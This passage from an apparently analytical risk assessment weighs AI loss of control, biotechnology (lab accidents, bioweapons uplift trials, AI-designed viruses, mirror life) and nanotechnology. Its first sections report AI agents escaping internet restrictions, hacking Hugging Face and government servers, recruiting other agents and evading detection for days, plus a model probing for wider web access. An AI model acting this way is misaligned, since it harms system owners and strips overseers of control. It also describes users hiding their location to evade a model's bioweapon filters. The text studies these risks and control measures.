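Other organisations have made similar mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic accidentally gave models internet access during testing, and that the models gained unauthorised access to other systems. OpenAI describes a test by an outside company, Irregular, in which a fictional target had the same name as a real website by coincidence. A faulty setup gave the model internet access, and it attacked the real site. That was largely a human error, and it provides little evidence about whether the model had unwanted goals. The Decoder's *After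 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had recorded dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

The incident that led OpenAI to stop training did almost no damage. On 20 September a research model had to find information about a blogger using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. It sent a test question about the capital of France, then 18 more questions, including four requests for ways to get wider access to the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

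OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. It had argued that the training was safe on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet, which was now false. The company also said that the reward signal in the run already penalised this behaviour correctly. So a correct reward signal does not guarantee good behaviour during training, though further training might have removed the bad behaviour. OpenAI resumed work on 1 October, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, and abandoned that model.

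### Could an uncontrolled AI kill millions?

None of these incidents killed anyone, so the case that AI outside human control could cause a global catastrophe rests almost entirely on theory. In a 2025 study, Michael Vermeer's team at RAND examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They found that each route would be immensely hard, but they could not rule extinction out.

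Extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe, so this finding is only weak evidence about smaller disasters. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) notes that an AI could still cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* disputes even the finding about extinction. It argues that once people had lost control, an AI could take as long as it liked, and could order some people to build weapons or kill others, as human rulers have done in many genocides. This is a fair criticism of any study that considers one weapon at a time. But it assumes a complete and permanent loss of control, which is the step that most needs evidence.

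An AI system that was not under full human control and tried to kill 10 million people would face many of the same obstacles as a human attacker. If it cut the power, for example, engineers could restore it by hand, and making a pathogen would require a laboratory. Unlike a human attacker, the system could run thousands of copies of itself and would not fear prison. But it would also need electricity and working computers, which people maintain for now, so an attack that wrecked the economy might disable the system too. A system with a poorly chosen goal could still cause such damage, but it would have difficulty sustaining a long attack.

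### Reasons for doubt, and the replies

The incidents themselves give sceptics a better argument than AI's long history without a catastrophe, which is weak evidence. The agents were never out of control for long. Hugging Face detected them and had begun to contain them before OpenAI made contact. The agents were also running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them, and it then deactivated and encrypted the main model involved.

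This is true, but OpenAI was slow to notice. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. One OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet as early as late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in July did not understand how serious this was. Nobody at the company noticed the Australian breaches for about two months. Containment worked partly because the agents were easy to catch. More capable agents might leave fewer traces. That is one reason to take seriously an investigator's view, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that this major warning shot "might be the last one we get".

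Sceptics can also point out that the test conditions were artificial. OpenAI had told the agents to hack software, given some of them impossible tasks, and left out protections that its customers' models have. In later tests, agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI added the instructions and software from its public product. This is strong evidence that ordinary safeguards help and that the July figures poorly predict what a customer's agent would do.

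However, the Hugging Face and Australian government servers were real. Developers will always have to train and test new models before they know which safeguards those models need. A hundredfold reduction would have cut 700 attackers to seven if the agents had acted independently, but one agent's messages drew in the rest, so a few might still be enough to start an attack.

The sceptics' best argument may be that institutions adapt. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company now monitors far more of its work, using roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as it takes to run the monitored models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order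 to stop, and that blocks all requests by default if it fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company also trains its most advanced models without live internet access. These measures are expensive, and a company that only wanted to look responsible would probably have chosen cheaper ones.

The September incident supports both sides. It happened after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, so they were not good enough. But staff stopped the run within hours of the alert, whereas the July attack had gone on for days. OpenAI then used AI agents to attack its own training environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses that gave limited internet access in almost every service that was still connected. METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in October. The number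 of weaknesses suggests that the earlier defences had depended partly on luck, though it is better that friendly testers found them. OpenAI adopted most of these measures voluntarily, and a competitor might not do the same.

People can reasonably disagree about the likelihood ratio of the July attack. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will escape human control with disastrous results in the next decade. If they think an incident like the one at Hugging Face had a 60 per cent chance of happening by now if such an escape is coming, and a 30 per cent chance if it is not, they should raise their estimate to about 18 per cent. If they raise the second figure to 50 per cent, because careless testing could well have caused such an incident anyway, their estimate should rise only to about 12 per cent.

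The July attack is still unusually informative because the first four links occurred together. Capable agents pursued an unintended goal, found an opportunity, and avoided being stopped for several days. Earlier experiments had mostly tested one link at a time, in laboratories. Multiplying four small probabilities as if they were independent would have badly underestimated the chance of the July attack, because the persistence that made the agents capable also led them to look for ways around their restrictions.

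### Verdict on loss of control

| Reading | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | No | The incidents were breaches of computer systems, with no known deaths |
| Present capacity | Not shown | Agents have escaped restrictions, but nobody has shown that they could resist a determined shutdown or kill on a large scale |
| Foreseeable capacity | Yes, with low to moderate confidence | Abilities are growing fast and the first four links have already held together on a small scale |

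Loss of control clearly meets the criteria of geographical reach and global collaboration. Software crosses borders easily, and no country can supervise every company that builds advanced AI. Severity and scale are more difficult because they depend on the last link.

The verdict on foreseeable capacity depends on how confidently this link can be ruled out. Suppose there is an even chance that AI gains the necessary abilities by 2036. To meet the minimum of 1 per cent per decade, such systems would then need a 1 in 50 chance of escaping control and killing 10 million people. For a disaster that killed 820 million, a chance of about 1 in 4,100 would be enough. There is little evidence for these probabilities, but after the events of 2026, putting them any lower would require a lot of confidence in developers. Many experts put the chance of an AI takeover well above both figures, though the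 superforecasters' lowest estimates are close to the minimum.

A few results would justify raising the verdict. The most important would be an AI system running for weeks on computers outside its developer's control, despite serious efforts to remove it. Another would be a repeat of the July attack at a company with full monitoring. It would also be a bad sign if the experiment by Højmark and colleagues gave similar results on new models that had completed their safety training.

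If that experiment instead showed that the grader had almost no influence on such models, the case for unintended goals would be much weaker. It would also be much weaker if independent auditors had full access to several companies' training records for a year or two and found few attempts to break out, even as time horizons kept growing. The same finding would be much less reassuring if the companies audited themselves. If time horizons levelled off, especially on untidy tasks without checkable answers, governments would have more time, but this would not show that the goals of existing systems were safe.

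## Testing biotechnology

The case against AI outside human control rests mostly on theory, but diseases have killed millions of people many times. Examples include the 1918 influenza and HIV, which has killed more than 40 million people since the early 1980s. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives an estimate of five to eight million Aztec deaths from smallpox in 1519 and 1520, after Europeans brought the virus to people with no immunity.

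These were natural diseases, so biotechnology has to qualify as a risk amplifier, by making pandemics more likely or worse than they would be naturally. It could do so through a laboratory accident, a deliberate attack, or the creation of a kind of organism that has never existed. Each route needs its own evidence because, unlike an accident, an attack requires great malice.

### Laboratory accidents

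In 1977 an influenza virus appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they pass from person to person, yet this one was almost identical to strains from about 1950. It had probably been kept frozen since then and escaped through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial that went wrong, though nobody has proved either. Most people who fell ill were young, because older people still had some immunity. About 700,000 people died, by one estimate.

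The other well-documented accidents and attacks since then killed far fewer people.

| Event | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1978 | Smallpox from a university laboratory infected a photographer who worked in the same building | 1 |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant | At least 66 |
| Oregon, 1984 | Members of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated restaurant food with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill | 0 |
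| United States, 2001 | Someone posted letters containing anthrax | 5 |
| Beijing, 2004 | Researchers caught SARS in a laboratory, and it spread to other people | 1 |

Anthrax rarely spreads between people, and health workers stopped the smallpox and SARS infections by tracing contacts. The 1977 virus was much harder to stop because influenza spreads easily.

Scientists first isolated a human influenza virus in 1933. If people caused the 1977 outbreak, there has been one accidental pandemic in 93 years, a rate of about 1.1 per cent a year, or 10 per cent per decade. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident three to five times less likely, the chance of one that kills 10 million people is between 1.6 and 2.9 per cent per decade. If there is only an even chance that people caused the 1977 outbreak, the range falls to between 0.8 and 1.4 per cent, which straddles the 1 per cent minimum.

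A rate based on one uncertain event is very rough, and conditions have changed since 1977. Laboratories have better equipment and rules, but there are many more of them, and some do riskier work. In 2011 two teams reported altering bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Such research may help health officials recognise dangerous natural strains, but an accident could now release something worse than an old influenza virus.

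Near misses still happen. In 2005 health officials discovered that a company had sent thousands of laboratories test kits containing the influenza strain that caused the 1957 pandemic and had not circulated since 1968. Laboratories destroyed the samples, and there were no known infections.

The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved, so it is unclear whether an accident has already killed 10 million people. Many virologists think the virus passed to people from animals at a market in Wuhan, while some intelligence agencies favour a research accident in the same city, mostly with low confidence. If investigators proved an accident, this route would qualify on actual harm. Such proof would not show that anybody had engineered the virus, since a researcher could have caught a natural one while collecting or storing samples.

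### Attacks by states and terrorists

States have come closest to making biological weapons that could kill millions. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme and produced smallpox for use in war. Its agency Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic notes that most of them thought their work was basic or defensive. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, but no state is confirmed to have released a contagious weapon since. One likely reason is that an epidemic would also spread to the attacker's own country.

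Terrorists have achieved much less. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s failed. Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed 14 people. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that the cult had not worked out how to release the sarin. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist in the American army's biodefence programme, who died before any trial.

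American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, and hardly any recipients have attacked anyone. This is good evidence that few people have both the skill to make a biological weapon and the wish to use one. However, the evidence comes from a period when acquiring the skill took years of training, and it would be a poor guide to the future if technology gave that skill to people who already wanted to kill.

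### From information to a weapon

An attacker who had a description of a dangerous organism would still have to obtain or build it, grow it without ruining it or falling ill, check that it still worked, and release it in a way that started an epidemic, all while hiding the work from suppliers, colleagues and the police. Much of the laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skills people learn by practice and find hard to write down, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy.

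Some barriers to building viruses fell before modern AI existed. In 2017 scientists rebuilt horsepox, a smallpox relative that does not harm people, from made-to-order DNA that cost about $100,000. They were experienced specialists, so their success does not show that a beginner could do the same.

Small improvements at several steps can compound. If AI raised a group's chance of success at each of five steps from 50 to 60 per cent, its chance of completing all five would rise from about 3 to 8 per cent. But if nearly everyone fails at one step and AI doesn't help with it, the overall chance would stay low no matter how much AI helped with the others.

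### AI's knowledge of laboratory work

The best-known test of AI's practical knowledge of biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, written by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness. It has 322 questions about laboratory problems. Virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent in early 2025, and METR reports that it outperformed 94 per cent of the experts. Anthropic describes similar progress by its own models, which have overtaken experts on several tests, especially in molecular biology.

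Companies rely heavily on tests like this. Epoch AI examined what they had published about biological risk and found that questions with fixed answers made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Such tests are cheap to run and easy to compare. But experts write the questions in technical language and choose the relevant facts, whereas a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know what to ask.

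*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether beginners could use this knowledge. Participants worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts using the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. Models working alone often did better than the beginners who used them, so the beginners were not making full use of the models' abilities.

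This large effect shows that AI has weakened the knowledge barrier, but nobody in the study entered a laboratory, so the result does not show that the same people could do the physical work.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The non-profit Active Site tested that in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models, with the models' biological safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without a teacher.

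The participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) succeeded.

AI gave some help with individual steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. It did worst at assembling DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because they could watch someone do the work.

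Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it, but a fivefold improvement was very unlikely.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If AI had doubled the odds, the researchers would have found no significant effect about 64 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 95 per cent if AI made no difference. Someone who initially thought a doubling was 50 per cent likely should therefore lower that estimate only to about 40 per cent.

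The trial also left out several difficulties of a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But a determined group could work for more than eight weeks and would have much better models today. Nobody knows whether AI's help with laboratory work has improved as quickly as its work on software.

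### Viruses designed with AI

Language models mostly help people carry out existing procedures. Other AI models can design new biological material, and in August 2026 the journal *Science* published the first complete virus genomes designed by such a model. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues started from ΦX174, a virus that infects bacteria and cannot infect people. They used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn to predict genetic sequences much as a chatbot learns to predict words.

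The team synthesised 302 of the most promising designs, and 16 worked, according to IBTimes UK's *First AI to Design Brand New Viruses Leads Scientists to Warn*. *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* (Ozkan, 2026) reports that the new viruses killed *E. coli* more effectively than natural ones. Mixtures of the new viruses also suppressed bacteria that had become resistant to natural viruses. This could lead to treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

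About 5 per cent of the designs worked, so a well-equipped laboratory could find a working one by testing a few hundred. But ΦX174 has one of the smallest and best-understood genomes of any virus, and the models had it as a template. A virus that causes a human pandemic must also enter human cells, survive the immune system and pass to other people, and nobody could safely test hundreds of candidates for these abilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, finds no published case of scientists using AI to design a new human pathogen and showing that it worked, though it describes the gap between design and physical production as narrowing.

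The researchers deliberately kept viral pathogens out of the training data, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*. This precaution is sensible, but it protects people only if other developers take it too. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote in a commentary that AI's ability to design viral genomes was no longer in question, and asked whether scientists could develop the technology without making serious harm possible.

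### What an AI company has found among its users

Trials show what volunteers can do, and companies can see what real users attempt. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people in countries it does not serve had hidden their location and used its models for research that could support biological weapons:

- **Chikungunya.** Researchers sought help with a grant application to make this mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity, at a military institute. Anthropic's filter blocked the requests.
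- **Bird flu.** One researcher exchanged thousands of messages about how the virus adapts to mammals. It has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but does not yet spread well between people.
- **Orthopoxviruses.** Someone used a recent model, Opus 5, to write a complete grant application in about an hour. The work concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox, but its aim was to weaken one of them.
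- **Venoms and toxins.** Two researchers in state-supported programmes designed toxins with AI, largely for medical purposes. Toxins cannot spread from person to person.

One company's filter is only a partial defence. Anthropic's filter confined the bird flu researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged that these gave mainly clerical help. But in the chikungunya case, the operators of the researchers' platform regained access within days of a ban and sent sensitive questions to other models with looser safeguards.

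Anthropic does not assert that any of these scientists meant to cause harm. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, reviewed the findings before publication and called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon, so both reactions are understandable. The cases are good evidence that researchers who work with dangerous viruses want American AI badly enough to evade controls, but not that a weapons programme exists. Without a comparison group, they also cannot show how much faster the work went.

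The company had also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic was confident that its 2025 models could not give much help to a sophisticated user, but says the evidence for current models is no longer certain. It treats Claude Mythos 5.1, released in the autumn of 2026, as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make new ones, but this conclusion depends heavily on the judgement of a small group of specialists, possibly fewer than ten.

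Outsiders can do little to check such conclusions. SecureBio reviewed one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports and described how an assessor with access to the company's private data could publish independent findings. Anthropic let outside groups test Mythos 5.1 for some other dangers, but it has not disclosed a similar review of the biological risk.

The company's safeguards have had gaps as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, until April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of Anthropic's suppliers and used the unfiltered models. An AI search of the conversations flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people paid to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, provided the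 AI search caught the worst cases.

### Forecasts of a human-caused pandemic

The Forecasting Research Institute used the Active Site trial to find out how laboratory evidence changes estimates of the overall danger. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of novices with AI would complete the central tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists were the least accurate group, with a median of 40 per cent.

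The same forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the answers were 0.005 per cent or lower and a quarter were 1 per cent or higher. After 65 of the forecasters saw the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2 per cent. These figures cover both accidents and attacks, with or without AI, so they do not isolate the risk from AI.

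Forecasters said they would raise their median estimate of the risk from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. A fivefold increase in success would roughly double their estimate, which suggests that they see skill as one of several barriers. They expected just 7 per cent of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030.

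An earlier survey by the institute, in 2025, was more worrying. Experts thought the annual risk would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a team of top virologists on SecureBio's test. The model o3 had already done so. The two surveys are hard to reconcile unless respondents gave much more weight to a practical trial than to a written test, as they probably should.

A steady risk of 0.2 per cent a year is about 2 per cent per decade, but 100,000 deaths is only a hundredth of the 10 million needed for a global catastrophe. The table shows what the forecast would imply for larger disasters.

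| If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an outbreak | Chance of 10 million deaths per decade | Chance of 820 million deaths per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Five times less likely | 0.08% | 0.004% |
| Three times less likely | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Half as likely | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| *Minimum needed to qualify* | *1%* | *0.012%* |

At 10 million deaths, the risk falls short in every row, but at 820 million it passes in two of the three. The bottom rows may be more realistic for a contagious disease than for a bomb, because an outbreak that has already killed 100,000 people would probably be hard to contain. The forecast is also much lower than the 1.1 per cent a year that the 1977 outbreak would suggest, even though that outbreak killed seven times as many people as the forecast requires. The forecasters must think either that laboratories have become much safer or that people did not cause the 1977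 outbreak.

### Are the old barriers holding?

Steph Batalis of Georgetown University, who doubts that skill is the main obstacle, told Transformer that having the skills does not necessarily make people want to use a biological weapon. The Active Site trial gives a different reason for scepticism, since most beginners failed with or without AI. The virologists' poor forecast also supports the sceptics, because it suggests that even specialists underestimate how hard their work is for others.

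By contrast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks that there may be many people who would kill millions if it were easy, and that "sooner or later one of them will do it". Jasper Götting of SecureBio sees a stark difference between searching for scattered facts and receiving a complete answer to a question. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects AI agents to start operating specialised design tools for people who could not use them on their own. This would combine the two kinds of AI that the novice trials and the virus study examined separately.

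People worried about this risk also object, with good reason, that the novice trials probably studied the wrong people. A trained biologist can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so AI may help experts more than beginners. Experts are also already much closer to being able to make a weapon. But there are far fewer of them, and the United States' experience with its own biologists suggests that very few want to kill. No public trial of comparable size has measured how much AI helps trained people with this kind of laboratory work.

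It seems most likely that the knowledge barrier has already fallen a long way, the practical skill barrier has fallen a little, and the intent barrier has not changed. Some people who want action now claim no more than this. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building layers of defence before AI's ability to help with biological weapons becomes undeniable. A RAND report from August 2026 calls such weapons a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). In 2024, RAND found little good evidence about engineered pandemics, and studies since then have filled only part of that gap.

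### Mirror life

All known living things build their proteins and DNA from molecules with a particular handedness. Each of these molecules has a mirror image that contains the same parts but, like a left glove on a right hand, does not fit in the same places. Mirror life would be a cell made entirely from these mirror-image molecules. Nobody has made such a cell, though chemists have made mirror-image proteins and short pieces of mirror-image DNA.

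In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium could be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of them had previously hoped to create mirror cells. Their argument has three main steps:

1. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or destroy a mirror bacterium.
2. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably be unable to attack it.
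3. It could feed on nutrients that have no handedness, so it might grow inside people, animals and plants, and persist in soil and water.

If all this is right, the harm could exceed that of any natural pandemic, because the organism would also damage crops and ecosystems. Survivors might not gain the immunity that an ordinary pandemic leaves.

This causal model describes an organism that does not exist, and each step has weaknesses. Most of the food in the environment has the wrong handedness for a mirror cell, so the cell might grow too slowly to do much damage. Some immune defences do not depend on shape, and chemists could make mirror-image antibiotics. Experiments on mirror molecules support parts of the first step, but no one can test a whole mirror cell without creating the danger.

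The scientists thought in 2024 that making a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would need large investments. That puts the earliest date at about 2034, just inside the ten years to 2036, though AI could bring it forward. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody makes one by 2036. The chance that it then escapes and kills 820 million people by the same date would have to be about 1 in 820 to meet the minimum for that many deaths. Nobody has the evidence to say whether the real chance is higher or lower.

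Mirror life is unusual because people could avoid the risk completely and give up few benefits. The most useful products, such as medicines that last longer in the body, need mirror molecules but not living mirror cells.

### Verdict on biotechnology

| Route | Actual harm | Present capacity | Foreseeable capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accident | Not shown, because the origin of COVID-19 is unresolved | Yes, with moderate confidence | Yes, with moderate confidence |
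| Attack by a state | No | Yes, with low confidence | Yes, with low to moderate confidence |
| Attack by a small group | No | Not shown | Yes, with low confidence |
| Mirror life | No | No | Possible, but the evidence is too thin for a yes |

A contagious disease can meet the criteria of severity, scale and geographical reach, as natural pandemics already have. Countries also depend on each other for protection, because an outbreak that starts in one country's laboratory can reach the rest within days. The remaining uncertainty is almost entirely about how likely biotechnology is to cause such a pandemic.

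Confidence is highest for accidents because they need no attacker and have probably caused a pandemic before. States meet the criterion of present capacity because the Soviet Union produced a contagious weapon decades ago, but confidence is low because there is little evidence that any government would release one. The verdict for small groups depends on AI continuing to weaken the barriers of knowledge and skill. That added risk should be counted only once, under either AI or biotechnology.

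COVID-19 is the strongest candidate for harm that biotechnology has already caused, and proof that it came from either animals or a research accident would settle whether it counts. An international record of laboratory infections, including the number of people exposed, would be better evidence about future risk than any argument about the origin of the 1977 influenza pandemic.

The most useful study of attacks would repeat the Active Site trial with current models and several times as many participants, and add a group of trained biologists. If AI made either group five times as likely to succeed, it would be much more plausible that small groups already have the capacity. If AI made no difference over several months of work, the verdict on foreseeable capacity should probably change to "not shown". An AI-designed virus that worked in animals would first strengthen the case for concern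 about states, because they have the laboratories to use such designs.

The clearest warning of mirror life would be a working mirror-image ribosome, because ribosomes make a cell's proteins and a mirror cell could not grow without them. Evidence that immune systems respond strongly to a wide range of mirror molecules would make the feared pandemic seem much less likely.

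## Testing nanotechnology

The catastrophic scenarios for nanotechnology involve atomically precise manufacturing, also called molecular manufacturing. The machine this would require, like a mirror cell, does not exist. Most nanotechnology sold today consists of nanomaterials, such as the fine particles in sunscreen and the carbon nanotubes in some batteries, so atomically precise manufacturing needs a separate test.

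### Hazards of nanomaterials

Nanomaterials can harm people who inhale them. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) describes a workshop where some experts warned that nanotubes and other nanoparticles might be hazardous in unpredictable ways. Researchers later found that some long, stiff nanotubes cause inflammation in mice much as asbestos does.

Asbestos is a rough guide to how much harm a nanomaterial could do. The World Health Organization estimates that exposure to asbestos at work kills more than 200,000 people a year, or about 2 million per decade. A nanomaterial would have to be five times as deadly to kill 10 million people in a decade. Any country can also protect its own workers by restricting a material, as many did with asbestos. Nanomaterials therefore fail the criteria of scale and global collaboration, although they still need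 ordinary safety testing.

### What a molecular factory would do

The engineer Eric Drexler made molecular manufacturing famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He now imagines a "nanofactory" that could fit on a desk. Tiny conveyors would carry simple molecules to arrays of devices, which would press them together so they bond in the right place. Larger machines would then join the parts into a product specified by a data file.

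Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists Drexler's performance targets. Each device would perform more than a million operations per second, and the factory would make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. It could also double the amount of production equipment in that time. Starting from one kilogram of equipment,

kilograms after *n* doublings = 2ⁿ

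Twenty doublings would take about 2.3 days and produce more than 1,000 tonnes, if energy and materials did not run out.

### Cheap weapons and grey goo

In *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, Pamlin and Armstrong worry about arsenals that could include masses of drones or cruise missiles, and nuclear bombs if nanofactories made it easy to extract and enrich uranium. Countries that could make everything at home might stop trading with each other, which would make conflict more likely. Arsenals would also keep changing, so rivals might never reach the kind of stalemate that nuclear weapons produced. One country might attack another to stop it from getting nanofactories first.

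All of this depends on a nanofactory, which Pamlin and Armstrong acknowledged nobody knew how to build. They considered 3D printing a precursor, and took the first 3D-printed gun, in May 2013, as a sign that people would very probably use nanotechnology to make weapons. The gun is good evidence that people would want to do so, but it has no bearing on whether a nanofactory is possible.

The better-known scenario is "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying machines outcompete living things and consume the Earth's resources. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* asks whether engineers, who can use better materials than living cells do, might cause this by accident or on purpose. Some bacteria can double every 20 minutes but have never overrun the planet, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them, so fast copying alone would not be enough. Pamlin and Armstrong thought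 people could detect and fight mass replication, though some machines might survive in places where removing them would cost too much.

Drexler himself moved away from free-roaming replicators. Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* explains that his first paper on the subject, in 1981, used living systems as a model, which is why early discussions focused on self-replication. In the 2004 paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that useful manufacturing does not need roaming replicators. A nanofactory could stay in one place and depend on materials that people supply. They considered weapons the greater worry because a roaming replicator would be hard to build and of little use.

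Their argument implies that accidental grey goo is very unlikely. The danger from rapid growth remains, because the owner of one nanofactory could use it to make more. Phoenix also thought somebody would probably try to make grey goo deliberately one day, though he expected other dangers to arrive first.

### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, thought molecular assemblers were physically impossible. He argued in 2001 that an assembler would need fingers to control every atom in a reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to fit into the space and would stick to whatever they picked up.

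*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* is a series of letters between the two men, introduced by the journalist Rudy Baum (2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed the atom-gripping fingers Smalley criticised. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build a cell's proteins, position reactive molecules correctly without gripping each atom. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water and cannot make a silicon crystal or a piece of steel. Drexler responded that his factory would contain no enzymes, and that holding molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart.

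Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very, very short".

Both men had something at stake, since Smalley feared that frightening stories would reduce public support for nanotechnology and Drexler wanted the United States to start a development programme. Drexler was right that chemistry does not need fingers, since every living cell carries out reactions without them. Smalley's doubt about the range of reactions was a stronger objection, because only experiments could resolve it.

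Living cells do not prove that Drexler's version of nanotechnology is feasible, because they use soft molecules in water, while his mature factory would be dry and rigid. At a 2005 debate in Nottingham, which the physicist Philip Moriarty helped to publish, one speaker called viruses and enzymes a "tremendous existence proof" of nanoscale machines, then asked whether they proved that Drexler's version was feasible.

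Official reviews were no more conclusive. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering wrote that they had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But Open Philanthropy found that their report discussed the idea in only two pages and cited little more than the published letters, one paper and one chemist's opinion. The US National Academy of Sciences gave the subject four pages in 2006. Its committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, the error rates or the speed of such a factory.

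Nobody has shown by calculation that molecular manufacturing is impossible, as physicists did for the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The best evidence on whether it is feasible is therefore what people have built so far.

### What researchers had built by 2026

A Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, has come closest to the chemistry Drexler proposed. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how its researchers put carbon atoms exactly where they want them:

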